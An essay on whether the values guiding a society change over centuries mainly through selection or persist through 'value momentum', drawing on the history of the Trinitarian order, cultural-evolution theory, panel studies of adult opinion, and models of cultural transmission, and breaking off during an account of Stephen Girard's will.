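# Selection and Value Momentum: Two Models of How Values Change over Long Periods

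## What are the two models, and what do they disagree about?

Selection and value momentum are two models of how the values that guide a society change over centuries. In the selection model, values prevail in the long run if their holders multiply, win conflicts or attract imitators. In the momentum model, present values last because people act on them, teach them to their children and recruits, and build them into institutions. Economists, philosophers and futurists have written about the question since at least the late 1990s, often in essays and blog posts.

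The Trinitarians are a convenient test case because their order had a single stated purpose. John of Matha founded it to buy back Christians from Muslim captivity in Spain, North Africa and the Near East, and Pope Innocent III approved it in 1198. Cipollone (2024) writes that under their rule the friars split all their goods into three equal parts, one for their own keep, one for the poor and one for ransoms. He calls this unique in the history of church property.

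Applied in 1198, the momentum model predicts that the order will still care about ransoming captives in 1698. Men join an order because of what it does, older friars train them in that work, the rule binds them to it, and donors give money for it.

The selection model's prediction depends on how the ransoms affect the order's growth. If they are a pure cost, a rival that spends less on them can open more houses and train more scholars, and after 500 years the Trinitarians will have either quietly relaxed the rule or lost their alms and recruits to others. If the ransoms attract donations, the practice pays for itself and should spread.

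At the 500-year mark, the momentum model's forecast looks like the better one. Walsh's encyclopedia article *Trinitarians* dates the last ransom to 1855 and gives an estimate of 9,692 captives freed by one branch alone between 1625 and that year. But competition affected the order throughout its history. Walsh notes that the ransom third strained the friars' resources so much that they could not afford large libraries or even pursue the canonisation of their own candidates for sainthood. Charles Moeller, in the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Order of Trinitarians* (1912), describes long lawsuits with the Mercedarians, another ransoming order, over the right to collect alms and receive legacies. He blames poverty for the relaxation of the rule. A third ransoming order, Montjoie, lasted only from 1180 to 1221 before it merged into the Order of Calatrava.

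The need for money also shaped whom the friars freed. They paid first for captives from the regions that had contributed, then led the freed captives in procession from town to town to attract more alms. So the third they spent on ransoms used up money but also helped raise more, and nobody in 1198 could have worked out which effect would be larger.

The order later split into three branches: the unreformed friars, a French reform and the Spanish Discalced (barefoot) friars. Only the Discalced survive. Their founder had set out to restore John of Matha's rule "in all its rigor", according to the Trinitarian Order's *History*. Someone who favours selection will say that the strict variant outcompeted the lax ones. Someone who favours momentum will answer that the strict variant existed only because reformers had a four-century-old text to go back to. The Discalced may also have survived by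 luck, with strictness having little to do with it. Moeller records that Joseph II suppressed the order in Austria and the Low Countries in 1784, that the French Revolution did the same a few years later, and that the remaining houses were in Italy, Spain and the Spanish colonies. The Discalced had begun in Spain and spread to Italy.

Five centuries is also a fairly ordinary age for a monastic institution. Rost, Inauen and colleagues (2008), in *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys*, found that abbeys in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland lasted almost 500 years on average, and that only a quarter broke up because abbots or monks put their own interests ahead of the abbey's. This is evidence about how long institutions survive, but an abbey can outlive its founders' values.

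### Values, and the ways a mix of values can change

*Values* here means what people or institutions pursue for its own sake or treat as binding, as shown by what they do as well as what they say. Evidence from actions matters most for institutions. *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who points out that in large complex systems it gets harder to isolate small parts that encode "values", because a great many parts affect the outcome. An institution's mission statement and its accounts are two such parts, and a budget that sends a third of its income to North Africa is better evidence of its values than a motto is.

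A value's *influence* is its holders' share of resources, power or numbers. *Value drift* is any lasting change in the mix of values that guides a society, whatever the cause, so it includes deliberate moral reform as well as slow decay.

*Selection* is change in that mix because holders of some values survive, grow or get copied more than holders of others. It doesn't require anyone to change their mind. If one sect averages four children per family and its neighbours average two, and the children keep their parents' faith, the sect's values become more common.

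*Random drift* is value drift without any such advantage. For example, a fever on the African coast might kill the friars who would have trained the next generation, or a copyist might garble a rule and the garbled version might stick. Small groups are especially prone to drift. It is easily mistaken for selection afterwards, since both leave some values common and others rare. The survival of the Discalced could be due to either.

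*Conversion* is change in a living person's values through argument, imitation, experience or pressure. It is a third source of change, alongside selection and random drift, and it partly overlaps with selection. When people adopt the values of whoever is rich or victorious, each of them converts, but the overall process is selection because the values spread through their holders' success. When people give up a practice because an argument persuaded them that it was cruel, and it would have persuaded them whoever had made it, the change doesn't depend on anyone's success.

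*Value momentum*, finally, is the persistence of values because the people who now hold them act on them, pass them on and build them into institutions. The phrase is a descriptive label and does not appear to be an established term. It can be misread because "momentum" in finance means that assets that have recently done well tend to keep doing well, whereas value momentum does not imply that a trend in values will continue. If a society has grown steadily more tolerant for two centuries, value momentum predicts that it will stay about as tolerant as it is now. Predicting that it will become even more tolerant requires a separate argument that whatever caused the trend will keep operating. People who say that history is on their side are usually predicting that a trend will continue, often with evidence that supports only the persistence of current values.

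Whether the Trinitarians' values have drifted depends on how specifically one describes them. Since the ransoms ended, they have worked in schools, parishes, hospitals and prisons, and with refugees and persecuted Christians. They no longer aim to buy captives out of Algiers, but arguably they still aim to help people who have lost their freedom, for the sake of the Trinity. Forecasters need to fix the level of description in advance, because otherwise defenders of the momentum model can claim success whatever happens by describing the values more abstractly.

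### Where the contrast comes from

Tomasik posed an early version of the question in *The Future of Darwinism* (2013). He observed that Darwinian competition recurs in physical, biological and social systems, but so does a trend toward cooperation, as in multicellular organisms and human societies. He thought it unclear whether competition or the deliberate decisions of a unified government would determine the future.

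In *Will Design Escape Selection?* (2022), Hanson made this a more specific claim about how people think. He argues that our best explanations of history's overall trends refer to competition and selection among species, cultures, empires, towns, firms and political factions, even though people made plenty of plans and many of them noticeably changed the details. But when people think about the future, especially futures they hope for, they switch to explaining things by design, such as wise institutions, planned cities and good people choosing together how to live. Hanson's example is H. G. Wells, whose dystopia in *The Time Machine* results from selection running its course and whose utopia in *Things to Come* results from conscious planning replacing competition.

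The inconsistency is real and fair to complain about, but it doesn't settle which mode of explanation is right for the future. Hanson asserts that selection best explains past trends, but he doesn't argue for this in the essay, and he explains recent history differently. He attributes modern changes in slavery, democracy, religion, fertility and much else to rising wealth, which he thinks has led people back toward the attitudes of foragers. In that explanation, living people change their values in response to comfort, which is closer to conversion than to selection. In a later essay, *the past and future of good and evil*, he reconciles the two explanations by saying that selection pressure on culture has been weak for the last few centuries, which lets values drift, and that stronger competition will eventually pull them back into line.

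Hanson's "design" also differs from value momentum. Design is deliberate, while momentum includes both designs that last and everything people hand down without planning to, such as manners, tastes and a sense of what is disgusting. So a person can agree with Hanson that planners rarely get what they planned and that large institutions rot, and still expect the values of 2026 to be recognisable in 2526.

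The question of whether values and competition will ever *decouple* underlies both contrasts. They are coupled as long as the values a person or group holds affect how much influence that person or group ends up with. They could decouple if some power ended competition altogether. They could also decouple if everyone planned so far ahead that people with any values adopted the same winning strategy and only later used what they gained, although this works only if they can trust their successors to want the same things. If neither happens, the outcome may be what Guive Assadi calls an evolutionary future, one that competition produces and almost no one would have chosen.

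The philosopher John Danaher complained in *Axiological Futurism* (2021) that futurists imagine enormous changes in technology but assume people will go on caring about roughly what they care about now. He proposed a systematic study of future values, which he called axiological futurism (axiology is the theory of what is good and bad). It examines which systems of values are possible and how a civilisation might move from one to another.

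In his scheme, an axiology specifies what is good or bad, who counts morally, how these goods and beings rank, and what attitude to take toward them, such as maximising or protecting. It can change when people add or drop a good, widen or narrow the circle of beings who count, or reorder their priorities. He sorts the causes into intellectual drivers (arguments, exposed contradictions, the example of an appealing person) and material ones, chiefly new technology. He suggests it is probably no coincidence that the legal abolition of slavery came after the industrial revolution had begun to replace some slave labour with machines. He expects the two kinds of driver to influence each other.

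Danaher's account is useful for describing conversion but leaves less room for selection. Danaher holds that all moral change ultimately comes down to individuals who change their beliefs and practices, and institutions that promote the change. The sect with large families is a counterexample, because the society's values shift even though no individual's values do.

Danaher concedes that precise prediction of future values is hopeless and aims for scenario planning instead. *Predicting what future people value*, an introduction to the field for effective altruists, argues against the objection that the research is wasted because our descendants will either share our values or have values we can't foresee. It replies that values have changed notably throughout history, that there is no reason to think they will stop changing with our generation, and that some changes may be predictable from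 the pressures behind them. When a reader asked what the field had achieved so far, the author claimed important considerations but no successful predictions. That assessment is about right, and although the considerations are useful, a model that has never predicted anything warrants only tentative confidence.

### Why the answer matters

Anyone who tries to change a society's values, by campaigning, teaching or founding an order, is relying on one of these models. Suppose reformers win over a tenth of a society, and a generation lasts 25 years. If the converts' descendants keep the value and multiply as fast as everyone else, they will still be a tenth of the society after 500 years, and the reformers will have changed it permanently. But suppose holding the value slows their growth, so that their numbers fall by 5% relative to everyone else's in each generation. After 20 generations, that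 ratio will have fallen to $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$ of its starting value, and their share of the society will be about 4%. With a 20% disadvantage per generation, their share would be about 0.1%, and with a 5% advantage it would be 23%.

Under selection, the effects of moral reform fade unless the new values compete well. How fast they fade depends on the size of the new values' competitive disadvantage, which people who debate the matter rarely try to estimate. After 500 years, much of the effect remains if the disadvantage is 5%, but very little remains if it is 20%.

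The two models lead to different practical advice. Under the momentum model, one should get the values right and then entrench them. Hanson, who thinks selection more likely to prevail, draws a harsher lesson in *On Evolved Values* (2021). Someone who builds a useful bridge or invents something for the general good may hurt the long-run reproduction of whatever in them or their culture led them to do it. There would then be fewer such acts in future, and he asks whether civilisation is really better off with more of them now and fewer later. His argument depends on that reproductive loss, which doesn't occur when others admire and copy the bridge-builder. His constructive advice, in *the past and future of good and evil*, is to mix what one wants to preserve, such as open inquiry, into an "adaptive cultural package", so that it is passed on along with traits that win.

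Both models can be partly true, and in the Trinitarian case they were. Friars kept an expensive rule for centuries because it was theirs, but relaxed it where money ran short. Selection also needs some momentum to work, because a group's growth would not spread its values if children and recruits did not keep them. The models disagree about values that put their holders at a disadvantage but are faithfully passed on. The forecast for such a value depends on whether the disadvantage, compounded over generations, outweighs the loyalty of those who inherit it and their success in winning converts.

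## How does competition change which values have influence?

In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) summarized Darwin's argument for natural selection as three conditions: individuals differ, some kinds survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents in the traits that made the difference. None of these conditions requires genes. Lewontin points out that a population would also evolve if children resembled their parents for cultural reasons.

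For values, variation means that people or institutions in a society pursue different things. The source of the differences doesn't matter. John of Matha designed his order, whereas nobody designs a mutation, and some critics think this undermines the comparison with biology. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, leading theorists of cultural evolution, reply that selection occurs whenever inherited differences affect survival or reproduction, whether or not those differences are random. The philosopher Tim Lewens (2024), in *Cultural selection*, adds that selection would play no part in the origin of good designs if inventors got everything right at the first attempt, but no inventor does. Hanson's contrast between design and selection is therefore less sharp than it sounds, because competition can sort the variants that founders and reformers supply.

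Transmission means children, recruits or successors end up with roughly the values of the people before them. Differential success means holding a value affects how fast its holders multiply, gain resources or attract followers. Selection can happen without scarcity. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, but selection still occurs if one divides faster. The values of a rich, peaceful society with room for everyone can change in the same way.

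### Births, conquest, wealth and imitation

Births are the channel closest to biology, but they spread a group's values only as far as upbringing passes those values on. In the earlier example, the sect has four children per family and its neighbours have two. If half of the sect's children leave to join the neighbours, the sect stays the same size while the neighbours grow in number, so the sect's share of the society falls.

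In a passage that Lewens quotes, Darwin argued that a tribe with many patriotic, obedient, courageous and sympathetic members would defeat most other tribes, "and this would be natural selection". Victors may drive out the losers and settle their land, or they may rule the losers and change their values. Hanson emphasizes the second outcome in *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, where he argues that history has selected empires for their ability to conquer neighbouring regions and make the residents more like the conquerors. A conqueror who only collects tribute gains influence for his own values because he commands more resources, but the residents may keep theirs.

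Wealth can shift influence without changing anyone's mind or family size. If people who value thrift reinvest more of their income than others, they come to own a growing share of the society and gain more influence over what it builds and teaches. Hanson is puzzled that so few groups exploit this. Returns on investment have long exceeded growth rates, so a religion or firm with a long view could buy future influence cheaply, yet most save little. One explanation he considers is that people entrusted with a fortune mismanage or steal it, so groups have put their effort into proselytising, fertility, prestige and war, where the gains are harder to steal. He also mentions a failure of transmission, in which families gain and lose a fortune within three generations because the grandchildren don't learn the habits that made the money. All of this is conjecture, and it leaves open whether selection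 would eventually favour patience, but it suggests why wealth may shift influence less in practice than compound interest implies.

Values can spread much faster through imitation than through births. Henrich argues that natural selection gave people a tendency to copy the successful, the healthy and the prestigious, because it is hard to tell which of a good hunter's habits make him good. If so, admired people's values may spread along with their techniques. Lewens, drawing on Azita Chellappoo's criticisms, thinks people are more selective about whom they learn from. A cello student may pick a teacher by reputation, but will leave if the lessons don't help.

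Imitation and births can also work against each other. Lewens imagines a seductive form of religious celibacy that ends its holders' family lines but spreads anyway, because outsiders keep taking it up. The Trinitarians come close to this, since their friars vowed chastity and the order could continue only by recruiting. In Lewens's opposite case, skill in preparing medicines keeps a family alive but hardly spreads beyond it, because it is so hard to learn that only the experts' own children have time to master it.

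Boyd and Richerson count imitation as cultural selection only when a trait helps its holders attract more learners. Suppose two ways of building a kayak have equally admired practitioners, but learners find one easier to understand and remember. That method will spread, but Boyd and Richerson attribute this to *transmission bias*, a bias in what learners pick up. Selection and conversion differ in a similar way, but they are hard to tell apart in practice, because people who admire a rich man also tend to find his creed convincing.

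### How fast selection works

Suppose that in each generation most people's numbers multiply by some factor $w$, while the holders of one value multiply by $w(1+s)$, counting only the children and recruits who keep the value. Here $s$ is the growth advantage. The ratio of holders to everyone else is the value's *odds*, and when one divides one group by the other, $w$ cancels. If $p_t$ is the value's share after $t$ generations, then

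$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,(1+s)^t.$$

A value that starts at 1% of the population has odds of 1 to 99. It reaches half the population when $(1+s)^t = 99$, or after $t = \ln 99 / \ln(1+s)$ generations. The results below assume 25 years per generation.

| Growth advantage per generation | Generations from 1% to 50% | Years from 1% to 50% | Share after 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 232 | 5,800 | 1.5% |
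| 5% | 94 | 2,350 | 2.6% |
| 20% | 25 | 630 | 28% |

Weak selection is slow on the scale of history but decisive over much longer periods. A value with a 2% advantage per generation takes 232 generations, longer than all of written history, to grow from a 1% share to half. Most of the change comes late, since the rise from 1% to 10% takes 121 of those generations. A historian who looked at the first 500 years would see a rise from 1% to 1.5% and reasonably attribute it to chance, but after 10,000 years the value's share would be about 96%.

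Selection can be much stronger in biology. Lewontin describes a gene in evening primroses whose pollen fertilises 2.7 times as many ovules as its rival's. If nothing opposed it, this advantage would cut the rival's frequency to a tenth in 2.3 generations.

Births are naturally measured by the generation, but wealth compounds by the year. If thrifty people's holdings grow 2% a year faster than everyone else's, and their heirs stay thrifty, their share of total wealth goes from 1% to half in 232 years. If the 2% advantage were per 25-year generation instead, the same change would take 25 times as long. Two people who agree that selection is "weak" may therefore disagree by that factor about how soon it matters, because one is thinking in years and the other in generations.

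The formula also assumes that $s$ stays constant, which is a strong assumption over 232 generations. A value that helps farmers may hurt city-dwellers. The long-run result depends on the average advantage, so a value whose advantage keeps changing sign may not spread. The formula ignores luck as well. In a town of a thousand people, a 1% minority is ten people, and one bad winter could kill them all whatever their growth rate.

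### Persons, firms, religions and states

Hanson's list of competing cultural units includes nations, languages, religions, cities, firms and families, but not every group of people belongs on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* explains that the philosopher David Hull used the word *interactor* for an entity that deals with its environment as a cohesive whole, so that its success or failure affects what gets reproduced. A firm fits this description well, since bankruptcy ends all its routines together. So does a state with an army and a treasury. A religion fits to the extent that it owns property, trains clergy and disciplines its members. Where believers have no organisation, competition acts on each family separately.

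A value can help people compete with their colleagues but hurt their organisation in its competition with others. A salesman who misleads customers may win promotion over honest colleagues, and juniors who want promotion will copy him. But a firm full of such salesmen may lose its customers to a more honest rival.

Self-sacrifice can become more common overall even while it declines within every group. In a made-up example, two tribes have 100 people each. In the first, 80 people are willing to sacrifice themselves for the tribe, and in the second only 20 are. Inside each tribe, the selfish multiply 10% faster than the self-sacrificing. But the first tribe wins a war, takes new land and doubles in size, while the second stays the same size. In the next generation, the self-sacrificing share falls from 80% to about 78% in the first tribe and from 20% to about 18.5% in the second. Across both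 tribes together, it rises from 50% to about 58%, because the tribe with more self-sacrificing people grew. If the wars then stop, the selfish will gradually take over both tribes. Self-sacrifice lasts only if the more self-sacrificing groups win often enough to make up for the losses inside each group.

In biology, selection at one level does sometimes oppose selection at another. Lewontin describes a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* in which defective particles crowd out normal ones inside the cell, but a mould with only defective particles dies. He also complained in 1970 that there were many theories of selection above the individual but almost no direct evidence for them. For human groups, much depends on how often groups go extinct, which has to be measured and can't be worked out by calculation alone.

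### Practices that win although nobody values them

Competition rewards whatever the contest measures, which may not be what the competitors care about. Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, simulated a profession that pursues a goal, such as true research findings, but ranks its members by a proxy, such as the number of papers they publish. In each round, the members choose how hard to work. Some members with the lowest scores then drop out, and slightly altered copies of the winners replace them. Over many rounds, this replacement shifts working practices toward raising proxy scores, even though the members also want to do their jobs well.

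The resulting damage depends on how good the proxy is. Braganza represents the mismatch between proxy and goal as an angle, whose cosine measures how much a practice aimed entirely at the proxy advances the goal. At 60 degrees, such a practice does half as much good as one aimed at the goal itself. At 90 degrees it does no good, and at larger angles it does harm. In the model, corruption levels off at a point that depends on the quality of the proxy and the strength of the members' own motivation, so conscience limits corruption but doesn't prevent it. These results come from a simulation, and Braganza concedes that evidence from any single real profession is hard to interpret, but the mechanism is simple enough that it would be surprising if it never operated.

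If we judge a hospital's values by its conduct, a hospital that has come to maximise patient numbers values patient numbers, even if none of its doctors do. The hospital's values have changed without anyone in it changing their own.

A practice can also spread when its users don't know what it does. The Tukanoan people of the Amazon grow poisonous manioc, a root vegetable, and make it safe in several steps. In one, they leave the grated root to stand for two days before baking it into bread. This removes poison whose effects are slow to appear, so people can't see that the wait helps. Women asked about their methods said they did as their mothers had done. Henrich takes this as a case of a cultural practice solving a problem in a way its users don't understand. Lewens objects that this doesn't explain how the wait began, since nobody would have had a reason to try it or to copy it. He suspects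 that people liked the taste of fermented food. The women try one another's bread at communal meals and know who bakes well. If he is right, people chose the method for its flavour, and the added safety was a by-product.

Values can also spread as by-products. If an empire expands because it has better cavalry, its gods and marriage customs may expand with it, whether or not they helped it win. Research on *over-imitation* suggests that something similar might happen when people copy the successful. In an experiment by Horner and Whiten, a demonstrator got a reward out of a transparent box by a series of actions, some of them plainly useless. Children copied the useless actions too, while chimpanzees skipped them. But as Lewens remarks, children in such experiments don't take off their sweaters because the demonstrator is wearing only a shirt. They copy what looks relevant. People who admire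 a successful merchant might likewise copy his piety, but not traits that seem unrelated to his success. A value that spreads this way has no advantage of its own, so it is vulnerable to rivals that have the same strengths, such as equally good cavalry, and a religion that uses fewer resources.

### Do people copy values faithfully enough?

Selection requires that successors resemble their predecessors, and critics have long doubted that ideas do. They first criticized the *meme*, Richard Dawkins's 1976 term for a unit of culture, such as a tune or an idea, that makes copies of itself as a gene does. The anthropologist Dan Sperber objected that similar ideas in different heads needn't be copies. Someone who tastes a good cake may bake a very similar one from what she already knows about baking, without copying any of the steps. Such reconstructions converge on certain forms, which Sperber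 calls *attractors*. If people reconstruct values in the same way, each generation will rebuild many of the same loyalties and resentments from shared psychology and circumstances, regardless of who won the last war.

Another difficulty is that a gene copy comes from one parent, while a child may get her belief in God from a whole village, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) points out. The anthropologist Adam Kuper adds that an idea about God is inseparable from the rest of the religion, which makes it hard to say what is being copied. Lewontin, writing with Fracchia in 1999, denied that culture has any analogue of reproduction and natural selection, and complained that evolutionary accounts leave out social power. This doesn't contradict his 1970 claim, which was only that cultural inheritance would be good enough *if* it produced the right resemblance.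 But he might not have approved of applying his three conditions to values.

As with the Trinitarians, whether a copy counts as faithful depends on how finely one describes it. A Tukanoan woman who bakes as her mother did may stand differently and grate faster. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes hopes to make the question easier to answer by linking the difference between replication and reconstruction to that between automatic and deliberate thinking. She agrees with Sperber's side that replication is the more faithful of the two. Lewens is less hopeful about exact measurement. He argues that in culture it is often hard to separate how successful a model is at leaving successors from how closely those successors resemble it. The Price equation, a general formula for selection, depends on that separation.

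Boyd and Henrich reply to the critics that selection needs the population to stay similar from one generation to the next, which can happen even when individuals copy badly. In their 1998 model, learners make frequent mistakes but also have a *conformist bias*, meaning they adopt the most common variant at a rate higher than its share of the population. This bias corrects many of the errors, so the next generation as a whole looks much like the last. They accept that less faithful copying requires stronger selection, but are confident that selection is stronger on culture than on genes.

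The reply rebuts the claim that selection requires gene-like copying, but it gives less support to claims about weak selection. Suppose that the holders of a rare value raise 2% more children than other people, but 5% of those children fail to pick the value up and nobody else adopts it. Relative to everyone else, the holders' numbers multiply by $1.02 \times 0.95 \approx 0.97$ per generation, and the value dies out despite its advantage. With 20% more children, the factor is $1.14$, and the value spreads. So an advantage of 2% will decide the outcome over thousands of years only if something keeps copying errors below about 2%, or corrects them. Conformity can correct errors in copying a value that most people already hold, but it adds to them when only 1% of the population holds the value, because it draws the holders' own children toward the majority.

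## How do present commitments carry values forward?

Value momentum depends on adults, their successors and their institutions, and any one of these can stop preserving a value while the others continue to. Stubborn adults can raise children who disagree with them, and a charter can stay in force after everyone who agreed with it has died.

### How much do adults change?

*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey 2020) compares two models of adult opinion. In the *settled dispositions* model, each person has a fixed tendency to answer a question a certain way, and any departure from it is temporary. In the *active updating* model, new experiences shift that tendency, and the shift lasts. The data came from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, which interviewed three panels of adults between 2006 and 2014. Each panel answered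 the same questions three times over four years.

The test compares how well a person's first and second answers predict the third. The second should predict it better if people change in lasting ways, but both should predict it equally well if people only fluctuate around a fixed baseline. Of the 183 items, 75 showed no sign of lasting change and 108 showed some.

A simple count therefore favours updating, but the amount of updating was tiny. One question was whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it all three times, 257 switched sides between the first and second interviews. If every switch had been noise, about 129 of those people would have repeated their new answer at the third interview. 147 did, so about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, seem to have changed their minds lastingly. That share was below 1% for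 most items and never above 5%.

Gay rights were an exception. All six items showed lasting change, during years when leading politicians were also changing their positions. American opinion on marijuana shifted too, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute that shift mainly to *cohort replacement*, in which older people die and younger people with different views take their place. Lasting change was also more common when something outside the person's head supported it. For example, someone who starts going to church makes friends there, which makes her more likely to keep going.

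In a follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) analysed each item separately in each panel, which gave 536 cases. The settled dispositions model fit better in 71% of them, the updating model fit better in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. The updating model fit better in all three panels for only three items: reading a newspaper, keeping a gun at home and going to a bar. Because the follow-up used the same data as the earlier study, it is more a check on the method than a replication.

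Both studies could understate lasting change, because careless answers look like temporary fluctuations. The 2020 method also can't detect a shift that moves everyone equally in one direction, which is a serious gap in studying value drift. The follow-up partly fills this gap, because a model with no change in the average answer fit 83% of the cases acceptably, although four years is a short time to look for drift.

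In *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), Lersch used much longer panels, some lasting 36 years, and concluded that adults do change in lasting ways. He let each person's answers follow their own upward or downward trend. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues report in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that, of Lersch's 428 items, 297 were best described by such trends and 112 by settled dispositions. They also report that the average person moved only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. Someone who kept moving in one direction at that rate for fifty years would end up about a third of a standard deviation from where she began.

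The disagreement is mostly about whether to count the items that change or measure how much they change. Edelmann and colleagues measured the amount of change for 609 items from seven surveys in five countries. They estimated how much of the variation in answers, excluding noise, came from people changing during the survey rather than from stable differences between people. The median share was 9.4% and the maximum was 26%. Questions about religious identity, gender roles and civil liberties had among the lowest shares. These figures don't show that childhood fixes people's values, because a 50-year-old's "stable" views include whatever she picked up at 30.

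Many of these items are opinions on policy, which can change while the values behind them stay the same. Two studies that measured values more directly found more change, especially among the young. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) followed Germans for up to 26 years and found that all the values it measured kept changing until about age 40. People came to care more about others and about order and tradition, and less about success and power. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years and found change mainly among Millennials.

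Change with age needn't alter a society's values. If every cohort becomes more attached to tradition between 25 and 40, and the age structure stays the same, society's overall attachment to tradition will stay about the same, because new 25-year-olds who are less attached to it replace those who have grown older. Society's values would change if one cohort aged differently from the last.

So adults' values are fairly stable over years and probably over decades. But this stability ends when they die, and over five centuries a society replaces its members many times.

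### The arithmetic of loss

*Retention* is the share of a group's children, recruits or successors who keep its values. Suppose the holders of a value have just enough children to replace themselves, a fraction $r$ of those children keep the value, and nobody else takes it up. After $t$ generations a fraction $r^t$ of the original number remains, so the number halves in $\ln 0.5/\ln r$ generations. At 25 years per generation:

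| Retention | Generations to halve | Years to halve | Left after 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.1 | 78 | 1% |
| 90% | 6.6 | 160 | 12% |
| 95% | 13.5 | 340 | 36% |
| 99% | 69 | 1,700 | 82% |

A sect that kept 95% of its children in each generation would still lose almost two thirds of its members in 500 years. Keeping 99% would be hard because, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano points out, human reproduction copies values badly. Yet some regional attitudes have lasted for centuries, so either retention was extremely high in those places or something made up for the losses.

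Even a little recruitment makes a large difference. Suppose retention is 95%, but 1% of outsiders' children adopt the value in each generation. The value's share, $p$, then settles where losses equal gains: $0.05p = 0.01(1-p)$, so $p$ is about 17%. Without recruits, the share would fall toward zero.

### Why minorities try harder

Parents can also respond to the danger of losing their children to the majority. The economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, built a model in which parents' effort depends on how common their values already are. There are two values, and each parent has one child. With probability $d$, the parent passes on her own value directly. Otherwise the child copies an adult picked at random from the whole society. If a share $q$ of adults hold the parent's value, the child ends up with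 it with probability

$$P = d + (1-d)q.$$

The term $(1-d)q$ represents the influence of the surrounding society. Children of majority parents will probably pick up the family's values from the neighbours even if their parents don't teach them, but minority parents can't count on this.

Parents in the model want children who share their values because they judge the child's life by their own standards, even if the child will have different ones. Bisin and Verdier call this *imperfect empathy*. But teaching takes time and money, and each further gain in $d$ costs more than the last. The extra effort pays off only if the child would otherwise have copied somebody with the other value, which has probability $1-q$. A parent who gains $V$ from having a like-minded child therefore raises her effort until the marginal cost reaches $(1-q)V$. If effort costs $d^2/2$, this gives

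$$d = (1-q)V.$$

Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the society, and both groups have $V = 0.8$. Minority parents choose $d = 0.72$, and majority parents choose $d = 0.08$. About 75% of the minority's children keep their parents' value, compared with 91% of the majority's. The minority still grows from 10% to about 16% of the society in one generation, because the 9% of majority children who switch come from a group nine times as large. As the minority grows, its parents choose a lower $d$ and majority parents choose a higher one, until the two groups lose equal numbers of children to each other.

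In the version of the model in Bisin and Verdier (2026), *Economic Models of Identity Formation and Cultural Transmission*, the first group's long-run share is $V_1/(V_1+V_2)$. Groups that care more about having like-minded children end up larger, but neither group disappears. This result depends on the groups adjusting their effort as their sizes change. If each group's effort were fixed, the group that passed on its values more successfully would eventually replace the other.

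The formula shouldn't be taken literally. It implies that a minority stuck at 2% cares only a forty-ninth as much as the majority about what its children believe, which is unlikely for a small strict sect. A more likely reason the sect stays small is that majority children rarely meet its members, let alone copy them at random. The model is more believable in its claim that parents work harder to pass on their beliefs when they can't rely on society to do it.

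This response also weakens selection. When one group in Bisin and Verdier's model has more children and parents choose their effort, the society stays mixed. With the cost function above and equal $V$, a group that has 20% more children per family settles at about 55% of the population. Its growth advantage shrinks as it grows, because its parents make less effort and parents in the other group make more.

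Minorities lose this protection if parents can't succeed alone. In a variant that Bisin and Verdier call "It takes a village to raise a child", parents' effort works only if the child also meets a role model who shares their value. A small minority has few such role models, so its parents' effort is largely wasted and they make less of it. The society then has a tipping point, and a value that starts below it dies out. If both groups care equally about passing on their values, the tipping point is half the population. A minority language might follow this pattern if children stop speaking it when only their parents do.

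A minority can try to preserve its values by influencing who its children grow up among. When Bisin and Verdier let parents choose neighbourhoods and schools as well as teach at home, the mixed society still persists. Parents can also marry within the group. In *Beyond the Melting Pot* (2000), Bisin and Verdier model minorities that search harder for partners from their own group and devote more resources to raising their children in its traditions. In *Religious Intermarriage and Socialization in the United States* (2004), Bisin, Topa and Verdier fitted a model of this kind to General Social Survey data and found that the rates at which Protestants, Catholics and Jews intermarried and passed on their religion were consistent with a strong preference for children of their own faith. This supports the assumption about what parents want, but it is weaker evidence about the eventual religious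 mix, which would take many generations to observe.

Much of this effort cancels out. In the model, the change in a group's share depends on the difference between the two groups' efforts, so both could cut back by the same amount and the society would follow the same path. But neither group can safely cut back alone. People may be giving up a great deal to maintain a value that seems to persist by inertia, including money for school fees, free evenings and a wider choice of whom to marry.

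### What Stephen Girard could not control

Founders of institutions hope to make values less dependent on families. An endowment can pay people to carry out its purpose, whatever their parents believed, and a court can punish trustees who ignore the deed.

Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia merchant and banker who died in 1831, tried harder than most to bind his successors. He left the city a fortune to build and run a boarding school for poor white male orphans. His will specified a wall ten feet high and fourteen inches thick around the grounds. It also barred ministers of every sect from holding any post at the school or visiting it, because Girard wanted to keep the boys out of religious quarrels until they were old enough to choose for themselves.

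Girard's relatives challenged his will, but the United States Supreme Court upheld it in 1844 in *Vidal v. Girard's Executors*, reasoning that its ban on clergymen was not a ban on Christianity, since laymen could teach it. Girard College later had a chapel where laymen led the services. This might have surprised Girard, who had named ships after Voltaire and Rousseau, and the trustees arguably followed the wording of his will without serving its purpose.

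They enforced the racial restriction for more than a century and defended it in court when Black applicants challenged it in the 1950s. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that the board running the school was a state agency, so its refusal to admit them violated the Fourteenth Amendment, which was adopted in 1868, 37 years after Girard's death. A Philadelphia court responded by replacing the city's board with private trustees, which allowed the exclusion to continue. In 1968 a federal appeals court ruled that this was also unconstitutional, and the first Black pupils entered that year. The school began admitting girls in 1984.

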